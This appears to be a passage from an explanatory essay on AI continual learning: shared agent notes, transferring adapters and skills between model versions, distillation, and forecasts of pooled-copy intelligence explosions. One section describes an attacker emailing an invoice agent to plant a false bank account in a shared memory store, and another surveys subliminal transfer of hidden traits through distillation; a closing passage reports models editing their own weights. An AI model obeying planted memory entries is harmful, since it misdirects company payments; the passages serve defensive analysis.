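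Text also costs money every time an instance reads it, unlike lessons stored in the weights. The example agent, which costs $15 a day, makes 1,440 requests in that time. At Mistral's price for cached text, adding 100,000 tokens of history to its context would cost another $10 a day, while a 1,000-token note would cost about 10 cents.

### Many instances writing at once

Philip and colleagues processed their problems one at a time. They did not test several instances writing at once, an instance reading an out-of-date store, or a different model reading the notes.

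Suppose two instances open the same 20-rule playbook and each adds a rule. If both save the whole file, the second save erases the first instance's rule. A system can avoid this by adding each rule as a separate entry, but the two instances may then add contradictory rules.

Instances that work at the same time also can't learn from one another's unfinished work. If a company gave the benchmark's 40 database questions to 40 instances at once, each would have to work out the columns for itself. If it ran them in batches of ten, only the first ten would have to do that, and the other 30 could use what they learned. Running more instances at once therefore finishes the job sooner but lets them learn less from one another.

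### False and malicious entries

When copies average their weight updates, a lesson that only one of them learned nearly disappears. A written note gives the whole lesson to every copy that reads it, so notes are a good way to share rare facts, but they spread false ones just as easily.

Some false notes will be accidental. A system that judges its own success, as ReasoningBank does, can mistake a failed attempt for a success and save a false lesson from it. Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked the agent for work it had not done, so a memory store that relied on their reactions would also record failures as successes.

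An attacker could also plant false notes. Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier emails a company's invoice agent and asks it to remember a new bank account. If the agent saves this in a shared store, another instance that pays the supplier next week may treat the account as part of the company's records. It has not seen the email, so it has less reason to be suspicious than the instance that wrote the note.

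Deleting the note may not be enough, because other instances may have written new notes based on it. Philip and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, limiting who can read and write it, and separating stores that have different security needs. With a record of sources, the company could find every note that depended on the email. Notes are easier to fix than weights, because a person can read, correct or remove them without retraining the model.

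If 1,000 instances each wrote five notes a day and a person spent 30 seconds checking each note, the work would take about 42 hours a day, or more than five people's full-time work. A company could have people approve only the entries that could do serious harm, such as bank details, and let later sessions test the others. For example, if an instance follows a note's advice to restart the server and the tests still fail, it can mark the note as doubtful for the next reader.

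## Moving learned skills to a different or newer model

Developers replace their models every few months. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) counts at least three changes to Apple's model for phones and other devices between mid-2025 and June 2026. A company that has spent a year building adapters, notes and skill files for one model has to find out which of them will work with the next.

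### Why an adapter belongs to one base model

An adapter changes particular tables of weights, so the new model needs tables of the same size in the same places. Chen and colleagues compared the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B with its successor, Qwen3.5-2B. An adapter made for the old model cannot load on the new one. The new model has 24 layers instead of 28, and 18 of the 24 use a different kind of attention that lacks the tables the adapter changes. The vocabulary is also larger, at 248,320 tokens instead of 151,936, and the tokens are numbered differently.

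Even when the sizes match, the numbers inside the model may have changed their meaning. Suppose one layer of the old model represents a foreign invoice as (1, 0) and a refund as (0, 1). An adapter for foreign sales tax has the row A = (1, 0), so it responds to foreign invoices at full strength and ignores refunds. Further training changes the representation of a foreign invoice to (0.6, 0.8) and that of a refund to (0.8, −0.6). The same adapter now responds to foreign invoices at 60 per cent strength and to refunds at 80 per cent.

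Chen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with adapters that had learned how 19 people tagged films. Each person had tagged 92 to 251 films, choosing from 15 tags, and the researchers held back a quarter of the films for testing. They moved the adapters unchanged from Qwen3-4B to an updated version with the same layers and vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and it fell for 18 of the 19 people. The new model also mistagged 23 per cent of the films that the old one had tagged correctly.

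### Adding the old difference to a new version

Researchers have had more success with the task vectors of complete models. *Chat Vector* (2023) gives the formula

θ_new = θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ_base)

where θ_base is a base model such as Llama 2, θ_chat is the version its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions, and θ_CP is the base after further training on other text. According to *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025), which applies the same idea to reasoning, the researchers used text in Traditional Chinese. The result could follow instructions in Chinese without any fine-tuning on Chinese instructions. Both fine-tuned models started from the same weights, however, which is the easy case for merging too.

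In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a real upgrade, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They subtracted the weights of Meta's base Llama 3 from those of the fine-tuned version, then added the difference to the base Llama 3.1, which has the same design and tokens. The table gives scores for the 70-billion-weight versions.

| Test | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 base plus the old difference | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned |
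|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Using software tools (API-Bank) | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The combined model reached about 95 per cent of the scores of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a result Cao and colleagues stress, but the old fine-tuned Llama 3 had also reached 95 per cent. The old skills survived the move almost intact, and the new base added nothing on average. With eight billion weights, the combined model scored about one point higher than the old one, but it still scored only 51.9 on API-Bank, where Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 82.1.

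The method looks more useful for specialised skills. Cao and colleagues moved a public medical version of Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 in the same way. It averaged 93.0 over six medical tests before the move and 89.8 after, while Meta's general fine-tuned Llama 3 averaged 77.5, so it kept about four fifths of its advantage. Its score for following instructions rose from 52.3 to 75.4. When the researchers added half of the medical difference and half of Meta's new general one, the instruction-following score rose to 82.3, but the medical average fell to 84.1.

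*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) also reports successful moves from Llama 3.0 to 3.1. Other results are less encouraging, including those for the film adapters and the Llama 3 adapter that damaged Aharon and colleagues' merge. *ReLoRA* (2026) suggests that reusing an adapter's weights unchanged may not account for how changes in the base model interact with the skill, so its method readjusts each adapter using the old adapter and the difference between the two bases. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the old adapter only as a starting point and trains it on new data with the new model.

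### Converting an adapter for a different design

If the layers don't match, a program has to convert the adapter first. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) finds the main directions in both models' weight matrices, calculates the conversion that lines them up best, and applies it to the adapter. The paper reports that this works between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without any training or data. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts the adapter during training to directions that the base model already uses, so the adapter is easier to move later. This works between image generators of the same family, but the paper describes transfer between families as a challenge.

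Chen and colleagues used a published method to convert adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The two models have the same number of layers, but the newer one arranges its attention differently and has a vocabulary six times as large. The converted adapters did poorly. This result covers one method, in the researchers' own implementation, so it doesn't show that other methods fail.

Another approach turns the weight difference into text. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version and generates text that favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. A model of any design can then train on that text.

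### Training the new model on the old one's answers

Distillation works between any two models that can do the same task. In its usual form, the training program lowers the difference between the probabilities p_T that the teacher gives to each possible answer and the probabilities p_S that the student gives:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(a) · log(p_T(a) / p_S(a))

where the sum runs over the answers a. Suppose the teacher rates a film's tag as "dark comedy" with probability 0.6, "violence" with 0.3 and anything else with 0.1, and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is

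0.6 · log 1.5 + 0.3 · log 0.75 + 0.1 · log 0.5 = 0.088

and it reaches 0 only when the probabilities match.

Chen and colleagues designed a version for phones, which may not have room for two models at once. The phone runs the old model with its personal adapter on stored film descriptions and saves the probability of each of 15 tags for every film. It then deletes the old model from memory, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to match the saved probabilities. The two models can have different vocabularies because the training matches probabilities for tags rather than tokens. Headlines have no fixed list of answers, so the old model writes a headline and the new one trains on that text.

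The researchers compared distillation with two alternatives for the Qwen upgrades. Using the phone maker's general adapter for the new model lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in the smaller size and 12.1 in the larger. Retraining on the films with the person's own tags raised accuracy by 2.4 and 2.3 points over the old model. Distillation, which used the film descriptions without the tags, kept the old accuracy and was at most 1.7 points behind retraining. For the larger model, it took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 and used 20 per cent of the battery.

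The gap was wider on other tasks. Retraining stayed ahead of distillation on headlines. On product ratings, distillation lost accuracy if the phone kept only 128 of the user's past inputs, and got closer to retraining if it kept them all. If the phone had kept no inputs, it could use public film descriptions or inputs generated by the new model, but the results were generally worse and some runs would not have finished within an eight-hour charge.

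Distillation worked well on stored films partly because the old model had trained on them and often reproduced the person's own tag. A phone that deletes the tags therefore still holds much of their information in its adapter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to extract some of it.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student that only copies finished answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose it tends to write 7 × 8 = 54 during a long calculation. The teacher's solutions all contain 56, so training on them never shows the student what to do after 54. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the solution and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point. The teacher would put most of the probability on 56 where the student wrote 54, and after the 54 it might favor rechecking the step.

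Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, write the loss as

L = (1/N) Σ KL(p_S ‖ p_T)

where the sum runs over the N tokens that the student wrote. The order of the two models is reversed, so the loss is largest when the student favours something the teacher considers very unlikely. The teacher has to process everything the student writes, throughout training, whereas Chen's phone ran its teacher only once. The two models also need compatible tokens. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that both vocabularies number in the same way.

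### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model could pick up its teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls, for example, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers and then names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal.

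A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's preference for owls depends on one weight, w_1, and its choice of numbers depends on w_1 + w_2. The teacher's w_1 is 1 higher than the original model's, which also raises its sum by 1. A student that starts from the original weights and trains to match the teacher's numbers raises both weights by 0.5, because both affect the sum equally. It gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers. In a model that started from other random weights, the numbers might depend on w_2 + w_3, and the same training would leave w_1 unchanged.

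This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the trait did not pass between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the two models must share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted those that named their teacher's favourite animal more often than every student in a comparison group whose teachers had no favourite.

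| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

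The trait passed between unrelated models far more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually small. Most of these models had only 160 million weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

On-policy distillation passed the trait on more easily, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. With this method, the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every token, including the animal's name, so the data is not really unrelated to the trait. In one pair of models of different sizes, almost none of the trait transferred once the researchers left the animals' names out of the loss.

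The effect also varies between models and settings. van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen, where training on numbers raised how often the model chose Donald Trump as its favourite politician from 0.06 to 78 per cent, but found almost no effect in Ministral, a model of similar size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually depended on the prompt. After training under Qwen's standard opening instruction, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that instruction and 12.9 per cent with no instruction. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model, so the LoRA adapter is not the only cause.

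A company that distils an agent into a copy of the same base model can't rely on reading the training data to keep the old agent's faults out, so it has to test the new agent's behaviour. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when each student model taught the next, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain.

### Rules that one model writes and another reads

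Written notes don't require models to have matching weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much one model gains from another's notes. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the shared memory system in the study.

The test has 97 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated bank customer. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Each agent tried every task four times and finished the first attempt at all 97 before starting the second. After each conversation, the agent wrote at least one rule in the form "when the customer wants this, do that" and saved it for later attempts.

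Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not the right action. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers then gave each model the rules that the other had written with corrections, without letting it change them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

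| What the agent could read | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents only | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Also its own rules, from success or failure alone | 10.3 | not tested |
| Also its own rules, from corrections | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Also the other model's rules | 28.9 | 31.4 |

Telling Mistral Large only whether it had succeeded in each conversation raised its success rate to 1.6 times the starting rate, and giving it corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved from the documents alone, compared with 5 with success-or-failure feedback. However, it was less consistent with corrections. After solving a task once, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with success-or-failure feedback.

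Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from reading Claude Sonnet 5's rules (95 per cent range 16.0 to 28.9), and Claude gained 6.6 from reading Mistral's (1.8 to 11.9), so both gains are probably real. Claude had solved 49 tasks that Mistral could not solve alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Claude could not. With the other's rules, each model succeeded in about 31 per cent of its attempts at the tasks it could not solve alone.

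Mistral did better with Claude's rules than with its own, but Claude's rules had an advantage because that collection was complete from the first attempt, while Mistral's started empty. By its fourth attempt, Mistral was solving 23 of the 97 tasks (24 per cent) with its own rules.

The readers also faced the same 97 tasks that the rules came from, and many of the rules contained the correct actions word for word. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer varies its words, so an agent still has to recognise when a rule applies. The study shows that a second model can use a good record of how to handle a recurring case, but it did not test whether the rules help with new kinds of case. The feedback was also always correct, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

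### When another model's notes do harm

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that written advice from a stronger model can make a weaker one worse. They had models solve mathematics and programming problems, turned the solutions into advice, and gave the advice to other models. The table gives the percentage of new problems that two smaller models solved. The stronger model was Qwen2.5-32B.

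| Model and test | No notes | Its own notes | The stronger model's notes | Notes from comparing both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 42.7 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.0 | 63.2 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, programming (HumanEval) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 34.1 | 48.8 |

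Chang and colleagues think such notes mix knowledge of the task with habits of the model that wrote them, such as how it tends to solve equations. A smaller model may not be able to carry out a method that suits a larger one. But Llama also lost ten points on GSM8K when it used notes it had written itself, so a change of model cannot be the only cause of such losses.

Their remedy, shown in the last column, has both models try the same problem. A language model compares a good solution with a poor one and writes down what the good one did and the mistake to avoid. When a model is given a new problem, a program selects notes on that type of problem from comparisons that involved that model. This method needs practice problems with known answers, which a company may not have for its own work.

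The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different kinds of notes. A bank's rule about which card to offer is equally true for every model, but how well advice on reasoning works depends more on the abilities of the model reading it. Tablan and colleagues also checked their rules against the correct actions before saving them.

### Prompts and skill files

The evidence on prompts and skill files is thinner. Tablan and colleagues mention two projects, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which both report that skills developed with one model remain somewhat useful to other models, but neither project was designed to measure this.

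The same difference between facts and habits should apply to skill files. Instructions for filing a foreign tax return remain correct after an upgrade, unless the law changes. An instruction to check every sum three times, added because the old model was bad at arithmetic, may only waste tokens on the new one. A company can find out which files still help by running the new model with and without each one. With 100 files and 50 test tasks for each, that would take 10,000 runs, or $1,000 if a run costs 10 cents.

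### Choosing a route

| Route | What the company needs | Cost of the move | Result in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the adapter unchanged | The same layers and vocabulary | Almost nothing | 7.2 points lost on film tags |
| Add the old weight difference | The same layers and vocabulary | Arithmetic on the weights | General skills about as good as before, four fifths of the medical advantage kept |
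| Convert the adapter | A way to match up different layers | Little or no training | Reported successes, and one conversion that did poorly |
| Distil | The old model and suitable inputs | 38 minutes on a phone | Old accuracy kept on film tags |
| Reuse written notes | A model that can follow them | Tokens each time it reads them | From 22.4 points gained to 16.4 lost |
| Retrain | Saved inputs and correct answers | A new training run | 2.3 to 2.4 points gained on film tags |

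Retraining is the simplest choice for a company that has kept its data and has only a few adapters. At the $91.79 that Fireworks AI paid for one training run, retraining 20 adapters would cost less than $2,000. For 5,000 customers with one adapter each, every upgrade would cost about $460,000, and the company would have to keep all their data between upgrades. Distillation needs less private data, but it also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes.

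Retraining on the original answers can produce a model that is more accurate on average but still annoys users by making mistakes the old model didn't. Chen and colleagues tested three upgrades to a new generation of model. In two of them, the retrained model mistagged more of the films that the old model had tagged correctly than the distilled model did.

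## How much shared learning could speed up AI progress

If a company's AI agents could pool what they learn at work, they might improve much faster than people do. Some writers expect this to speed up AI progress, because copies of a model could also work as AI researchers.

### The argument from copying and pooling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their memories, so that each would know what any of them had learned in the previous hour. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

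In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgement and tacit knowledge, and copies of whole teams that work well together. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Larger populations have historically produced more new ideas, so Patel expects a firm with millions of copies to innovate faster. He was only 25 per cent sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

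In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel considered what would happen if the copies also learned on the job. One AI would in effect learn every job in the economy, and it might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

The argument has several premises, which depend on different claims about what copies can do.

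| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| One trained expert can do many people's work at the same time | Copying |
| Copies can learn different things and combine them without losing much | Learning in parallel |
| More copies keep finding useful new lessons | Learning in parallel |
| Copies learn from the work itself, soon enough to use the lessons | Continuous learning |
| Copies working as researchers find better ways to build AI | Copying, if the weights already contain the research skills; continuous learning, if they don't |

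Copying alone gets more work done but doesn't make any copy better than the first. It could still speed up AI research if the first copy were already a capable researcher. The explosion Patel describes needs all three.

### What each extra copy would find

Suppose a job has 10,000 possible lessons, all equally likely, and each copy meets one at random. With L lessons and N copies, the average number of different lessons they find is

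L × [1 − (1 − 1/L)^N]

because (1 − 1/L)^N is the chance that every copy misses a particular lesson. Real lessons are not equally common. The last column of the table assumes that the second most common lesson turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. About one copy in ten then meets the most common lesson, and one in 98,000 meets the rarest.

| Copies | Different lessons found, if equally common | Different lessons found, if unequally common |
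|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 2,813 |
| 100,000 | Nearly all 10,000 | 8,562 |

Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies the number of lessons found by only 1.6 if every lesson is equally likely to be found, but by three if some are likelier than others. With unequal odds, the first copies find fewer lessons, but later copies keep finding new ones for longer.

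Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the same point about consultants. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see nothing important that the others had missed. He suspects that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. This would happen if, for example, there were endless lessons to learn and the i-th most common came up with a frequency proportional to 1/i². The number of lessons found would then grow roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred times as many copies would find about ten times as many lessons.

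A reader replied in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site that AI research has many more rare situations than consulting, so even the billionth copy would see something important. That may be true, but a lesson that only one copy in a billion learns will usually be useful to few of the others. Such a lesson matters most when it is valuable even if it comes up only once, like a new research idea or a warning about a dangerous fault. The copies also need a way to keep it, since averaging what they learned nearly erases a lesson that only one of them has.

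The same arithmetic applies to competition between companies. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast website, August 2026) predicts that learning from use will increase the leader's advantage, because the best model attracts the most users and learns the most from them. In the table, a company with ten times as many copies as its rival has a large lead at first, but almost none once both have found nearly everything.

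Some lessons also have to be learned in order. Suppose a project needs ten lessons, and no copy can look for the next one until some copy has found the one before. Each copy tries one approach a day, has a 1 per cent chance of success, and shares any success overnight. On average, one copy needs 1,000 days, ten copies need 105, a hundred need 16 and a thousand need ten. A million copies also need ten days, because each lesson takes at least a day. Waiting also limits the speedup. If a fifth of a research project consists of waiting for training runs to finish, extra copies can make it at most five times as fast.

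### Copies, chips and experiments

Every running copy uses chips that researchers could use for experiments. AI companies already use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to run models rather than develop them, according to Patel's June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

If research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power for experiments, a hundred times as many researchers would produce ten times as much. They would produce about seven times as much if running the AI researchers took half of the chips used for experiments. Nobody knows the true relationship, and the gain would be smaller if researchers mostly wait for experiments.

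Forethought, a research organisation, considers how far AI could improve its own software without more chips. In its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the key moment is when a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. As a rough guess, the two groups together might then achieve about ten times as much as the humans alone, because each is good at different things. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computing power could stop progress from accelerating, since some improvements to algorithms work only in larger training runs.

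### How many examples a lesson takes

Copies can share only what they learn, and models need far more examples than people do. Patel claims, without explaining the figure, that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. He notes that Cursor's Tab model has the same simple goal in every request. An agent learning how a particular company works gets far less practice at any one task.

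One reply is that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Another is that AIs doing research could invent a better learning method. Forethought points out that a trained network often fails outside its own field, while a learning algorithm usually works in many. AlphaZero's algorithm, for instance, mastered both chess and Go. If AIs doing research inside a data centre found a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs, a few months might be enough to gather the data for most jobs.

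Patel finds this implausible, because the researchers would have to discover how to learn efficiently while lacking the ability themselves. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed doubts that they could even recognise a good method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. He argues that even a method that needs a thousand times fewer examples wouldn't help with most work, because the useful data doesn't exist in any form. The internet is full of computer code, but it has no equivalent collection showing how people close investment deals or win elections, only descriptions and advice.

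Forethought acknowledges a related problem with sharing discoveries. Today's models understand current AI methods because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them. If AI copies invented a new method, a few reports on it would teach the next model much less, so the copies would have to produce a large and varied set of examples, much as SEAL did for a single passage. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, since each new method would require roughly the same amount of extra work.

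Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between models and people is a matter of degree. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, he says models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and that coming training runs will use 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with no more computation per example, would therefore soon be far more capable than anyone. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

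### Lessons that take years

Copies learn fastest from tasks they can repeat. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program with a missing feature, and a test shows which ones succeeded. They cannot all practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would block them. Patel suggests this is one reason agents have improved more slowly at using websites than at writing code. Developers can build imitation websites, but it is much harder to imitate a court case, an election or the first five years of a business.

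Pooling gives copies more of these slow events to learn from. If 10,000 copies each ran a small business for two years, they would have 10,000 outcomes, while a person might see two or three in a career. But they would still wait two years for the outcomes, and the businesses would differ in many ways, so it would be hard to tell which of a copy's decisions had mattered.

Patel also discusses what he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, could probably beat a human beginner after both had played for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He considers this approach much more speculative in the real world. Reed thinks some of it is impossible, because no simulation can supply information about what customers want before they choose.

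Reed concludes that automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. Companies would have to send their models out into the economy to learn, which would be slow, expensive and visible to everyone. The intelligence explosion Patel describes also depends on models learning this way, but he expects it to go much faster once they can learn on the job.

### Whether the weights have to change

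Patel himself describes the view that a company might not need to update its model's weights if an agent could keep all its experience in its context. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so a context that could hold six months of experience might be long enough.

The agent in the earlier cost example reads and writes about 4.3 million new tokens a day. Over 125 working days, or about six months, that comes to about 540 million tokens. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says the longest contexts hold one to two million, hundreds of times fewer. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, needs 320 kilobytes of cache per token, so six months of work would take up about 170 terabytes. Newer models store their caches more compactly, and most of those tokens would be routine output that the agent never needs again, but it still needs a way to choose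 what to keep. Patel says that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

He compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending in one beginner after another, each with written advice from the last. No amount of advice would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. The comparison suits physical skills better than office work, where the missing lesson is often a fact that fits in a sentence. Collins's laser builders fall between the two, since they understood the physics but could not learn the rest of what they needed from written sources.

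Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that AI does not have to learn as people do, just as airliners did not have to copy birds. He expects larger models with better context and memory to do the same job as human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress. Transformer quotes him as saying that models at roughly their current level would transform the economy even if they never learned continually. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for context combined with stored memories, which its writer expects to replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

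Experiments so far support parts of both positions. In the comparison on 109 tasks, putting experience in the context helped agents much more than training on it did, as Lambert would expect. But on Continual Learning Bench, even the best systems that kept their experience as text made less than a third of the possible improvement.

To put lessons into the weights, Patel favours *on-policy self-distillation*, in which the teacher is the same model after a long session of work. No one has to supply a reward, and the student learns only what helps with the task rather than the whole transcript. But the method can pass on only what the model understood during the session, and a method of this kind did slightly worse than no learning at all in the 109-task comparison.

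Google's Titans design takes a middle course. According to Transformer, it keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory module whose weights change while the model runs, whenever the input is surprising.

If each user's agent learned in its own weights, someone would still have to pool the results. Pathways AI suggests a repeating cycle in which agents learn separately, the developer merges their weights, and all the agents restart from the merged model. It calls merging strong, but in the experiments described earlier, merging mostly preserved what the copies had in common and diluted what was special to each. Patel expects researchers to solve the problem eventually, but thinks pooling many versions may be harder than updating one. Separate weights also take more computing power to run, because a server works efficiently only when thousands of sessions share the same weights. He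 estimates that a single user with private weights could need more than a hundred times as much computing power. An adapter would avoid most of that increase if the user's lessons fitted into it.

### Forecasts, and where things stood in late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job differ partly because people mean different things by it.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
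| Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, June 2025 | A 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028 that AI learns on the job as well as a person |
| Patel, June 2025 | A 50 per cent chance of the same by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Another 5 to 10 years to reach human level |
| Andrej Karpathy | About ten years before agents can do everything a human colleague can |

Transformer reports Douglas's forecast, and Karpathy's comes from *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's summary of an interview. Karpathy was allowing for several missing abilities, not just continual learning. Kokotajlo gave his reason in a comment on Patel's essay. He expects AI to become better than people at programming first, which would speed up research on everything else, including learning. Patel answered this kind of argument in December by noting that companies pay experts to build training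 exercises for spreadsheets and web browsers, which would waste money if their models were about to learn such things by themselves. He acknowledges that a company might still find it cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have each agent learn it separately.

Douglas's forecast looked too optimistic by late November 2026, although people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". Cursor was updating a model from its users' sessions, but only from the pooled reactions of many people. In August, Patel still wrote about continual learning as a future development. Pathways AI described the existing kind as "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of text files that software loads into an agent's context.

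Companies had begun to sell something in between. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its platform collects data on how well an open-weight model does a customer's work and retrains the model on that data. The founders keep people in control of the training, which they consider safer than letting models improve unsupervised.

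Researchers also tried the direct edits to weights that Patel had imagined. In November, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, had raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra was repairing a known fault in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training data included accounts of people doing similar work.

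Two weeks later, researchers at six American universities posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited its own. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model withdrew five of its eight attempts, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.
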